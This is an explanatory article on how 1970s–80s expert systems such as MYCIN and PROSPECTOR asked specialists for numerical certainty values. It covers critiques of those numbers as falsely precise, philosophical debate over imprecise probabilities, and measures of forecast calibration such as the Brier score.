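# False precision in experts' probability estimates, and the alternatives proposed for expert systems

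## Rule-based expert systems and the numbers they asked experts for

False precision means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence warrants, as when someone paces out a field and reports its length as 91.44 metres. In the 1970s and 1980s several artificial intelligence researchers came to think that expert systems had this fault. These programs reproduce a specialist's judgements in a narrow field, using knowledge obtained from specialists. Their builders interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor or a geologist, wrote down what the specialist knew as hundreds of short rules, and asked for a number to go with most of them, because few of the rules held every time. The critics doubted that anybody could give such numbers consistently, and if nobody could, the program's results were doubtful too. They proposed recording uncertainty in other ways, as a range instead of a single number,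 a word from a fixed list, or a written note of the exceptions or the reasons. Defenders of probability theory answered that experts could give usable numbers if the builders asked for the right ones and combined them correctly.

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on choosing antibiotics, and its method of handling uncertainty became the standard one for expert systems. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it the "granddaddy of expert systems", though the group itself gave that title to DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN's builders left an unusually full record of their work, including their disagreements, in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe. Buchanan was a computer scientist who had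 worked on DENDRAL. Shortliffe was a medical student who had discovered artificial intelligence in a course on models of thought, and MYCIN grew into his dissertation.

### Rules, chains and the people who supplied them

A rule states that if certain conditions hold, a conclusion follows, often with a measure of certainty attached. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives an example about a bacterium grown from a patient's sample. If the organism is gram-positive (it keeps the violet dye in a standard laboratory test), is round, and grows in chains, then there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The rules were stored in the knowledge base, the program's collection of facts and rules, and a separate part called the inference engine applied them. This separation was meant to let a doctor add or correct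 a rule without changing the rest of the program.

Programmers chain rules by using the conclusion of one as a condition of another. A program can chain forward, from known facts to what follows from them, or backward, from a question to the facts that would settle it. MYCIN mostly chained backward. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that drew a conclusion about an organism's identity, then looked for rules that would establish the conditions of those rules, and asked the doctor when it found none.

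In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle, a member of the project, reproduces an exchange that shows such a chain. The program asks whether anyone added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. The doctor types WHY repeatedly, and the program replies with its rules. If someone added the enzyme, there is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism contaminated the sample. If an organism comes from a normally sterile source and is not a contaminant, there is strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease. If there is significant disease, and the infection and the organism are known, the organism definitely (1.0) calls for treatment. So three rules, each with its own number, connect a detail of laboratory procedure to the decision to treat.

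The rules and numbers came from domain experts, the specialists whose judgement a program was meant to reproduce. A knowledge engineer, who usually knew far less about the subject, questioned the experts and turned their answers into a form the program could use. MYCIN's first experts were Stanley Cohen, chief of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, and Stanton Axline, a physician in the infectious disease division. Shortliffe was the knowledge engineer, and at each meeting he showed them what followed from the rules they had stated.

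The chapter *Knowledge Engineering* describes the work as a loop. The expert proposes a rule or a change, and the engineer enters it and reruns some old cases to check that they still work. The two discuss any problems, and then the expert tries new cases until the program fails again. The team had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts wanted to see similar rules, mainly to help them choose the number for a rule's strength. They found it hard to say how strong a new piece of evidence was on its own, and easier to say whether it was stronger or weaker than other evidence.

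### The probability theory that lay to hand

DENDRAL's rules carried no numbers because they stated flatly what followed from what. In medicine, however, Cohen and Axline kept using phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to" when they stated a rule, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book. The team therefore planned to attach a weight between 0 and 1 to each conclusion and treat the weights as probabilities. Understanding why they changed their minds requires four ideas from probability theory.

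A probability can describe a frequency, such as the share of coin tosses that come up heads. It can also describe a *degree of belief*, which is how strongly a particular person expects something, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A doctor wondering whether a patient has meningitis needs the second meaning, because that patient either has it or does not. Both kinds of probability follow the same laws, including the rule that the probability that something is true and the probability that it is false must add up to 1.

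A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. P(h | e) is the probability of a hypothesis h given the evidence e, and it is easy to confuse with P(e | h), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. In an invented example, 10 of 100 feverish patients on a ward have a certain infection. A rash appears in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. The probability of a rash given the infection is 8 in 10, or 0.8. The probability of the infection given a rash is 8 in 26, or about 0.31, because 26 patients have a rash and only 8 of them have the infection.

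*Bayes' theorem* is the formula that leads from the one to the other:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

On the invented ward that is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26, or 0.31 again. P(h), the probability of the infection before anyone has looked for a rash, is called the prior probability. The theorem appeals to builders of diagnostic programs because they can use it to calculate exactly how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and most medical programs of the time used it.

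This is easy with one symptom. With several, someone has to specify how the symptoms occur together, which requires the fourth idea, *independence*. Two symptoms are conditionally independent given a disease if, among people who have the disease, having one symptom makes the other neither more nor less likely. The probability of both symptoms given the disease is then the product of their separate probabilities given the disease. According to Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, symptoms are conditionally independent when they are linked only by the diseases that cause them. Fever and chills are not conditionally independent, since patients with a high fever tend to shiver.

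### Why MYCIN's builders did not simply use Bayes' theorem

Suppose a program has to distinguish ten infections using twenty findings, each either present or absent. If the findings are conditionally independent given the infection, the program needs one probability per finding per infection, 200 in all, plus ten priors. If they are not, it needs a probability for every combination of findings for each infection. Twenty findings make 1,048,576 combinations, so the total for ten infections exceeds ten million. No hospital has seen enough patients to estimate that many probabilities, and no expert would answer that many questions.

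The usual way out was to assume that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that all findings are independent given the disease. People in the field called this "idiot Bayes", a joke about the simplicity of the method. It makes the sums practical, but the assumptions are often false, and Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the wish to escape them as the reason why MYCIN's builders went their own way. (He also argues that they did not escape, because their scheme brings in independence assumptions of its own.)

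The other problem was a lack of data. Shortliffe and Buchanan raised it at the start of *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, the 1975 paper that presented their alternative and was later reprinted in the book. They accepted rigorous probabilistic analysis as the ideal, but argued that it is seldom possible in medicine because data are so few and knowledge is so imperfect. Physicians still reach decisions, so an expert's judgement would have to stand in for the missing figures.

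It was still unclear what an expert's number meant, and the 1975 paper illustrates this with the streptococcus rule. The expert had said that gram-positive round bacteria growing in chains were apt to be streptococci, and had put his belief in that conclusion at 70%. This looks like a conditional probability, P(streptococcus | these three findings) = 0.7, and the expert might well agree to that. But then P(not streptococcus | the same findings) would have to be 0.3, which made him uneasy and which he would not accept. He held that the three findings were evidence *for* streptococcus to the degree 0.7, but were not evidence *against* it to any degree.

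The expert may have refused because he never meant his number as a probability. On this interpretation, he meant how much the findings supported the conclusion, and support for a conclusion does not leave a remainder that counts against it. A defender of probability could reply that he had confused how likely the conclusion was with whether the findings had made it more likely. The probability that the organism is not a streptococcus can be 0.3 even though every finding made streptococcus more likely than before. On the invented ward above, a rash raises the probability of infection from 0.1 to 0.31 but still leaves a 0.69 probability of no infection. The team had learned that an expert could readily give a number and then reject what followed from it. They concluded that he had not meant a probability, and this shaped the system they built.

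Shortliffe and his colleagues wanted a program that made good decisions in a way that doctors could understand. When Patrick Suppes, the Stanford philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed them to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians do reason or how they ought to, they answered that they were doing neither.

### The arithmetic of certainty factors

The result was the certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how far evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. A factor of 1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means the evidence has disproved it, and 0 means there is either no evidence or as much for as against. The program printed a phrase before each number, with "strongly suggestive evidence" for 0.8, "suggestive evidence" for 0.7 and "weakly suggestive evidence" for 0.4.

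On paper, the builders defined the certainty factor in terms of probability, as the share of the initial doubt about a conclusion that the evidence removes. If a doctor's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the evidence has removed 0.4 of the initial 0.8 doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.5, while the conditional probability is 0.6. The two figures nearly coincide when the starting belief is close to zero, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives this as the source of the confusion between them. The definition also answers the expert's objection, because a certainty factor of 0.7 for streptococcus implies −0.7, rather than 0.3, for "not streptococcus".

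Hardly any expert worked through that calculation. For some rules the team took figures from published studies of how often a disease occurs, but for most, someone simply named a number. *Knowledge Engineering* reproduces a session with the 1974 program in which the user types in a new rule, one condition at a time. The organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, was isolated from the blood, and probably entered through the gut. The user types the conclusion as "it is probably a bacteroides". The program then prompts for the certainty of that conclusion on a scale from 1 to 10, and the user enters 9. The program displays the finished rule with "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)" in place of "probably".

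Once every rule has its number, the program needs ways to combine them. Heckerman, who trained in both medicine and computer science, shows the main ones on a small example. Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr. Watson, who hears a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so Holmes thinks of ringing another neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, who sometimes drinks but is much more reliable. Three rules cover the case:

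- If Watson calls, conclude that the alarm is sounding (0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, conclude that the alarm is sounding (0.9).
- If the alarm is sounding, conclude that there is a burglary (0.99).

Suppose that both neighbours report the alarm. Two rules now support the same conclusion, and MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors x and y with the formula x + y − xy, which here gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Watson's call raises the certainty from 0 to 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.5 below full certainty. Gibbons's call closes nine-tenths of that gap, which adds 0.45. The order of the calls does not affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

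The program then reasons from the alarm to a burglary by multiplying the certainty of the condition by the certainty factor of the rule: 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. A long chain of uncertain rules therefore ends in a weak conclusion, as it should. The 0.94 measures how far the two calls should raise Holmes's belief in a burglary, whatever that belief was before the calls, and is not the probability that someone has broken into the house.

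Many rules have more than one condition, and the conditions may be uncertain. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN used the lowest of their certainties, on the principle that a conjunction is only as certain as its least certain part. Shortliffe gives the example of a rule whose three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so together they get 0.6. The expert had given the rule itself a certainty of 0.8, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

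When some rules supported a conclusion and others opposed it, the program at first subtracted the amount against from the amount for, so a single unfavourable rule could cancel most of the effect of many favourable ones. Eight or nine favourable rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one unfavourable rule at 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199. To prevent this, the team changed the formula around 1977 to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two amounts. The same case then gives 0.199 / 0.2, which is above 0.99.

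The fall to 0.199 did so much harm because the scheme had a cut-off at 0.2. If the program held a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less, it treated the condition as not known, and the rule did not fire. Shortliffe says that the team selected the value empirically. Without a cut-off, the program would have followed up the faintest hints and bothered the doctor with questions whose answers could hardly change the outcome. But the cut-off also means that a small difference in an expert's number can decide whether a rule fires. Suppose that a fact known for certain leads through three rules with factors 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. The product is 0.196, so any further rule that depends on the conclusion does not fire. Had the expert said 0.41 instead of 0.4, the product would have been 0.201, and the further rule would have fired.

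The wording of a rule could matter as much as its number. MYCIN's format discouraged rules of the type "if A or B or C, then D", and the team usually split them into three. If each of the three has a certainty factor of 0.5 and A, B and C are all certain, the program counts them as separate pieces of support and reaches 0.875, whereas the undivided rule would have given 0.5. An expert who thought of the rule as one piece of knowledge would not have expected the higher figure. The builders knew of the discrepancy but doubted that it would make much difference in practice.

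### What went into a single number

The group deliberately kept certainty factors simple. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a long internal memo on their weaknesses, outlined five alternative versions, and argued for considering one that would also have used prior probabilities. The group never built it because time was short, the program was already performing very well, and some members preferred to ask an expert for one number per rule rather than two or more, even if that was less sound in theory.

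*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that a certainty factor combined several judgments in one number. One was how much more probable the conclusion became. Another could be how much was at stake. For example, a rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so that the program would not overlook it when choosing a treatment. The number also reflected how "flaky" the rule was. A factor of 0.2 might mean that the expert was fairly sure of a modest effect, or that the expert suspected some connection but was only 20% sure that it existed. Nobody reading the rule afterwards could tell which was meant.

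In MYCIN's rules, excluding those that reach their conclusions with certainty, the numbers experts chose cluster around 0.8 and 0.2. The builders suspected that experts found 0.8 less binding than 0.9 and often chose 0.2 because it was the program's cut-off. If they were right, the experts were using a scale with a thousand internal steps to express something closer to "strong" and "weak", and the choice of 0.2 reflected the program's design as much as medical judgment.

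The group argued about this in February 1976 over a new set of rules for meningitis, and its emails from that week survive. Victor Yu, the physician writing the rules, wanted many small clues to add up, and he gave them factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Under MYCIN's formula, four clues at 0.05 combine to 0.19, which leaves the conclusion unknown, and a fifth raises the total to 0.23, above the cut-off. Carli Scott, a programmer on the project, defended Yu, writing that he had fixed a scale for the strength of evidence and kept to it even when he disliked the program's answer. But she also reported that he had adjusted various factors while looking for a scale that would work with the combining formula and the cut-off, which weakens the idea that the numbers were purely medical judgement.

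William Clancey, a student on the project, accepted rough numbers higher on the scale because he had found that sizeable changes to them made little difference to the program's behaviour. But numbers below 0.2 determined which rules fired, and he objected that nobody had a sure sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. He also doubted that Yu or anyone else could weigh a clue without considering the other clues. Yu replied that he had kept his clues separate because they were independent of one another.

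Jan Aikins, another member, worried that once the group had said what 0.5 and 0.7 meant, it would have to do the same for 0.25 and then 0.225, and she did not think medical science was exact enough for that. A Stanford professor of infectious diseases had also told her that even if the specialists there settled on the right factors, those on the East Coast would probably disagree. Aikins wanted the numbers to give doctors a "commonsense referent" for how far to trust a rule, and feared that searching for the right figure would take up time better spent adding medical knowledge.

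## The argument that the required numbers are falsely precise

Aikins doubted in 1976 that medicine was exact enough for a certainty factor of 0.225. Nine years later, Bonissone and Decker, two researchers at General Electric, turned a similar doubt into a general argument against the numerical methods of expert systems in *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (1985). These methods need an exact figure for every uncertain fact and every link between facts, and the figures have to be consistent with one another. Experts and users find it hard to give such figures consistently. An interval is no easier to supply than a single number, since an expert who answers "between 0.6 and 0.8" has named two exact numbers. The program then puts the figures through long calculations, and the result looks as exact as the calculations were. Bonissone and Decker concluded that the methods require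 "an unrealistic level of precision" and that the resulting figures do not express how uncertain anyone really judged the matter to be, a problem they also call "fake precision".

MYCIN's arithmetic illustrates the argument. A condition with certainty 0.6 and a rule with certainty 0.8 give a conclusion with certainty 0.48. If the expert would as readily have given the rule 0.7 or 0.9, and the condition's certainty could as well have been 0.5 or 0.7, the conclusion's certainty lies anywhere between 0.35 and 0.63, yet the program records 0.48.

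Bonissone and Decker cited a 1978 paper by Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist, and Stephen Pauker, a physician, who had observed that people readily give qualitative estimates of likelihood but are "often notoriously unwilling to give precise numerical estimates". Bonissone and Decker inferred that any scheme which relies on consistent and precise numbers from its users "is bound to fail", and they proposed a short list of probability phrases instead. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The quotation is about people's willingness to give numbers, and MYCIN gave good advice with numbers that its experts had supplied. The argument also conflates willingness to give numbers with the accuracy and consistency of those numbers. Experts might reluctantly give good numbers or willingly give inconsistent ones.

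### Reluctant experts and changing answers

Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, described experts' reluctance to give numbers from the interviewer's point of view. His example is a rule for an investment adviser: if the client's income bracket is 50% and the client studies market trends carefully, there is evidence (0.8) for investing in high technology. Doyle wrote that an expert will quickly suggest the words of such a rule but may try to avoid attaching 0.8 or any other number to it.

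Experts' reluctance to give numbers proves little by itself. People who would rather not put a price on their house can do it when they have to, and an expert may hesitate only because she expects to be held to the figure. Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988) give a better reason to take the reluctance seriously. They examined the phrases that referred to likelihoods in word-for-word transcripts of medical decisions. The speakers seemed to hold likelihoods mostly as categories and orderings, with a few landmarks for comparison, only some of them numerical. This fits MYCIN's experts, who found comparisons easier than numbers. If a doctor's knowledge has this form, she has to construct a number on the spot when asked for one. Still, a transcript records only the words people chose, and someone who says "likely" might give much the same number every time if asked.

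Doyle reported that experts' answers to a repeated question frequently changed with the day of the week, their emotional state and the questions that came before. He cited no measurements, so he was probably drawing on the experience of people who built such systems. He cited the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had noted in 1981 that answers also depend on how the interviewer phrases the question.

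Unstable answers do more damage to an exact number than reluctance does, but they don't make it worthless. A bathroom scale whose reading wanders by a kilogram still tells people roughly what they weigh, and misleads them only if it displays grams. If an expert says 0.6 on Monday and 0.8 on Thursday, having learnt nothing in between, the builder can take her to mean something like 0.7, give or take 0.1. What she has given no basis for is a distinction between 0.70 and 0.72. (A steady answer can also be steadily wrong. Whether the things that experts rate at 70% come true about 70% of the time is a separate question, which psychologists have studied directly.)

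### Numbers that contradict one another

Numbers are consistent if they can all be right at once under the laws of probability, and an expert can break this requirement without noticing. Suppose that a builder asks a geologist about a certain mineral, E, and an ore deposit, H. In this invented case she answers:

- The probability that a site has the mineral, P(E), is 0.3.
- The probability of a deposit where the mineral is present, P(H | E), is 0.8.
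- The probability of a deposit where it is absent, P(H | not E), is 0.1.

Picture 1,000 sites. The mineral is present at 300 of them, and 240 of those have a deposit. Of the other 700 sites, 70 have one. That makes 310 deposits, so the overall probability has to be 0.31:

P(H) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

But when the builder asks her for P(H) directly, the geologist says 0.2. Each of her four answers sounds reasonable, but they cannot all be right. Her other answers imply that 240 sites have both the mineral and a deposit, more than the 200 sites that would have a deposit if P(H) were 0.2.

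The contradiction causes trouble as soon as a program uses the numbers. PROSPECTOR, which a group at SRI in California built in the 1970s to advise geologists searching for ore, let its users be unsure of what they had seen. If a user gives the mineral a probability of p, and the user's observation bears on the deposit only through the mineral, the laws of probability give the deposit a probability of 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). Suppose the user sees faint signs against the mineral and lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2. The deposit should become less likely, because the mineral is evidence for a deposit, but the formula raises the deposit's probability from its starting value of 0.2 to 0.24.

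Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) expected inconsistencies of this kind in subjective statements. *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, their paper behind PROSPECTOR's method, modifies Bayesian inference to cope with them. The method keeps all four of the expert's numbers and interpolates between them. The deposit's probability is 0.1 if the mineral is certainly absent, 0.2 if the user has learnt nothing new, and 0.8 if the mineral is certainly present. Two straight lines join these three points, and the program reads intermediate probabilities from the lines.

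| Probability of the mineral | Deposit, by the laws of probability | Deposit, by interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 (nothing new) | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With interpolation, evidence against the mineral lowers the probability of a deposit, as it should. But the program still contains the geologist's contradiction, and the figures in the right-hand column don't follow from any consistent set of beliefs. Szolovits and Pauker write in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that Duda and Hart's scheme needed "fudge factors" to keep the estimates from contradicting one another. They had run into the same problem with PIP, a medical program. When they tried to give every item in its network a prior probability and every link a conditional one, the numbers were under more constraints than they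 could satisfy, and repeated small adjustments did not make them consistent.

MYCIN's rules also had conflicts. The certainty factors that one observation gives to mutually exclusive conclusions must not add up to more than 1, but Shortliffe noted in a 1976 memo that the rules often broke this limit. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes another kind of conflict, which Clancey found by writing three rules about whether to expect rain. A forecast of a 20% chance and the presence of many clouds each counted slightly in favour (0.1), and summer counted heavily against (−0.9). He believed each of these numbers, but when all three conditions held, MYCIN's arithmetic gave −0.71 while his own judgement was 0.5, because he gave clouds and a 20% forecast far more weight in summer than in winter. He blamed the way he had divided up the rules, since clues that affect each other's meaning belong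 in one rule.

The program's builder can also prevent the geologist's contradiction by asking her for fewer numbers. Three numbers determine every probability involving two yes-or-no facts, so the fourth is unnecessary. If he asks only for the three in the list and calculates P(H), no conflict can get into the program. The belief networks of the 1980s work this way. But the geologist would still put P(H) at 0.2 if asked, and the arithmetic doesn't show which answer she should change. Lowering either P(E) to 0.14 or P(H | E) to 0.43 would make her answers consistent. Changing only P(H | not E) would not, because even at 0 the calculated P(H) is 0.24. A program that calculates 0.31 settles the conflict without consulting her, using an exact figure that is not her opinion.

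### What the number stands for

Even steady and consistent numbers can be hard to interpret. In MYCIN, 0.2 could mean a small but definite effect or only a suspicion of one. Some of MYCIN's rule writers could have stated their doubt separately, for example by saying they were 90% certain of a strength of 0.5, but the program had no place to store this.

A 0.2 that means a small, definite effect should be treated differently from a 0.2 that means a suspected connection. If a large study confirms the connection, the first rule keeps its 0.2, while the second might now deserve 0.8. When five rules at 0.2 support the same conclusion, MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.67. That is sensible for five small, independent effects. But if all five rules depend on the same doubtful theory, they are all right or all wrong together, and having five of them adds much less support.

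The team had also adjusted some numbers for how harmful a mistake would be, as when it gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients. With that weight included, the number no longer measured how likely the infection was. If a new antibiotic made *Pseudomonas* easy to cure, the rule's number ought to fall, even though the organism would be as common in burns as before.

Most of this is a stronger objection to certainty factors than to numbers in general. A builder who wants a probability can ask how many of 100 burned patients with an infection have *Pseudomonas*, and can record the danger of missing it separately. In 1976, Aikins feared that carefully defined numbers would start quarrels with specialists elsewhere. Yu counted such disagreement as an advantage of specific criteria, because a doctor on the East Coast who had data against a rule could then challenge it.

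Doyle objected more broadly that the numbers "do not actually mean exactly what they seem to mean". He based this on reported experiments in which most systems performed the same after their builders altered the numbers by less than 30%. He suspected that a 0.3 usually stood in for exceptions that the expert knew about but had not yet listed. The same experiments also suggest that the false precision does little harm, since changes of that size did not affect most systems' performance.

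### Ignorance and balanced evidence

A point probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another, taken from a magician's pocket, has never been tossed. Many people would give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, although only the first estimate is based on a record of tosses.

Probability theory can express the difference, but needs more than one number to do so. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss stays near 0.5 for the familiar coin. For the magician's coin, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should arrive at 11/12, or about 0.92. A program that stores only the current probability of each conclusion cannot make this distinction. MYCIN could at first, because it stored belief for and against a conclusion separately, so 0.9 on both sides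 differed from 0 on both sides. From about 1977 it kept only the net figure, partly to reduce computation, and both cases became 0.

Several philosophers think that a single number would be the wrong response to thin evidence even for someone with unlimited brainpower. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) sets out this view before arguing against it. In its example, a stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next thing will be toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems arbitrary, and it is natural to give a range instead, perhaps 10% to 80%. The philosopher James Joyce agrees that exact degrees of belief are psychologically unrealistic, but his main objection is that imprecise ones are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, called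 the demand for exact ones "the sin of false precision".

Joyce's version of imprecise belief is more elaborate than a range. In the model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes, a person's state of belief is a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim an exact number and is updated in the standard way when evidence comes in. The interval from the lowest number to the highest leaves out some of the information in the set. For the magician's coin, heads and tails might each range from 0.1 to 0.9, but those two intervals don't show that any function giving heads 0.9 gives tails 0.1. The set can also be too broad. If it includes every possible probability function, then however many heads come up, some function gave tails such a high probability at the outset that it still does, and the range never narrows.

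### Whether bets can settle the number

An old method gets an exact probability from anyone willing to choose between bets. An interviewer offers a doctor two tickets. One pays $100 if her patient's infection is streptococcal, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If she prefers the first ticket when half the balls are red, the interviewer raises the share to three-quarters, lowers it if she switches, and continues until she has no preference. The share of red balls at that point is her probability. Because the method always produces a number, it might seem that experts had exact probabilities all along and only needed the right questions.

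But the procedure would produce a number even if the doctor had none in mind. If her opinion is no more definite than "between 40% and 80%", she will still choose a ticket each time, more or less on a whim, and her choices will narrow to a single figure. To find out whether she had that figure in mind beforehand, the builder would have to repeat the procedure on a different day, from a different starting point. If the second run gives 0.55 instead of 0.7, the precision came from the procedure rather than from her opinion.

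This reply does not answer Elga's argument, because he does not assume that people have numbers in mind. He argues that someone without them could reasonably turn down free money, on any natural account of how she should choose. Let H be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

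A bookmaker offers A and, immediately afterwards, B. The person knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money, and does not change her mind about H in between. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not H is true. If she has an exact probability for H, she will accept A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she will always accept at least one. If she has a range of 10% to 80%, A is worth taking at some probabilities in the range and not at others, and the same is true of B, so it seems she may refuse either bet. She may then refuse both and end up with nothing when she could have had a certain $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do that.

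Some defenders of imprecise belief accept that a rational person may refuse both a bet on an event and the same bet against it. Isaac Levi, who had proposed a rule of choice that can permit this, embraced the result. Teddy Seidenfeld passed on a story that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse both bets, and added that he was sure "cowards may be rational".

Others look for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves some freedom, and Elga considers several. A person could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45%. She would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the exact probability she wanted to avoid. (The philosopher Sarah Moss later showed that people following this rule don't always bet like someone with exact probabilities. Elga accepted the correction and judged the rule to be in "even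 worse shape" than he had thought.) Another possible rule is that her range narrows when she acts, so that refusing A commits her to thinking H at least 60% likely. But then putting on a rain poncho would make her confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

A more promising idea is that someone who refuses A should plan to accept B. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is considering B, and in another she was only ever offered B. Accepting B would have exactly the same consequences in both, so Elga concludes that it cannot be rationally required in one and optional in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Philosophers who defend "resolute choice" disagree, because people who keep to their plans can do better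 over a series of decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reject Elga's assumptions about sequences as too strong, and argue that someone with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable series of choices. Elga's bets alone do not settle whether one should judge each choice by itself or the series as a whole, and much of the disagreement depends on that question.

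Two other objections to Joyce do not involve money. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, builds on a puzzle by Roger White. You have no idea whether some claim is true. A friend who knows takes a fair coin, paints whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim showing, so it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. On Joyce's account, your belief in heads, which was exactly one half, now becomes as vague as your belief in the claim. The same would have happened if the denial had come up. So you knew before the toss that you would soon have a vague belief about heads, yet you held an exact one. This conflicts with the Reflection Principle, roughly that people should already believe what they expect to believe later. Topey concludes that Joyce's defenders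 must either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept an exact probability in this case.

The other objection concerns Joyce's view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he cannot combine this view with imprecise belief. They use scoring rules, which penalise a stated probability according to how far it is from what happens. Under a strictly proper rule, people expect the smallest penalty only if they state the probability they really hold. If the penalty is the square of the error, for example, an expert who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.25 for saying 0.9. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler rely on a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. So a builder who interviews experts can use such a rule to reward an honest number but has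 no equivalent reward for an honest range.

Even if Elga is right, a working doctor need not have an exact number. His conclusion is about perfectly rational people, and he notes that his arguments don't address theories of how less ideal people should act on imprecise beliefs. He also leaves open whether the evidence singles out one number, so two perfectly rational people might look at the same evidence and hold 0.3 and 0.6, as long as each figure is exact. An exact figure would then help a person or a program make choices that don't undermine one another. It would not show how precisely the evidence had settled the question, though a doctor reading 0.48 on a screen might well think it did.

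## How well experts estimate probabilities

Doyle complained that experts' answers changed with their mood, but he offered no measurements. For decades, other researchers had been measuring how well people estimate probabilities, mostly by recording the probability that someone gave to each event and then counting how often events given the same probability happened. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed dozens of these experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* and published updated versions up to 1982.

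### Calibration and discrimination

If a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of pneumonia and the patient turns out to have a cold, 70% may still have been the right estimate, so it takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they rate at 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability they use. If only 60% turn out to be true, they are overconfident, and if 80% do, they are underconfident.

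In an invented example, three doctors each see the same 100 patients with a bad cough, 30 of whom have pneumonia. Dr Ames gives every patient a 30% probability of pneumonia. Dr Bell and Dr Cole both listen to the patients' chests and sort the patients into the same three groups, but assign different probabilities to the groups.

| Patients | Of whom have pneumonia | Dr Ames's estimate | Dr Bell's estimate | Dr Cole's estimate |
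|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 (10%) | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 25 | 10 (40%) | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 25 | 15 (60%) | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.165 | 0.23 |

Ames is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the patients he rated at 30% have pneumonia, but his estimates don't help in deciding whom to treat. He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. One common measure of discrimination is the probability that a random patient with pneumonia has a higher estimate than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Ames gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Bell and Cole both get 0.77, even though Cole's estimates are all too high, because the measure depends only on how they rank the patients.

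The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. When Cole put the probability of pneumonia at 90%, the squared difference was 0.01 if the patient had it and 0.81 if not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

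The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. In the example, the uncertainty of the cases themselves contributes 0.21, since 30 patients in 100 have pneumonia. Sorting the patients lowers Bell's and Cole's scores by 0.045 each. Poor calibration then adds 0.065 to Cole's score, making it worse than that of Ames, who examined no patients.

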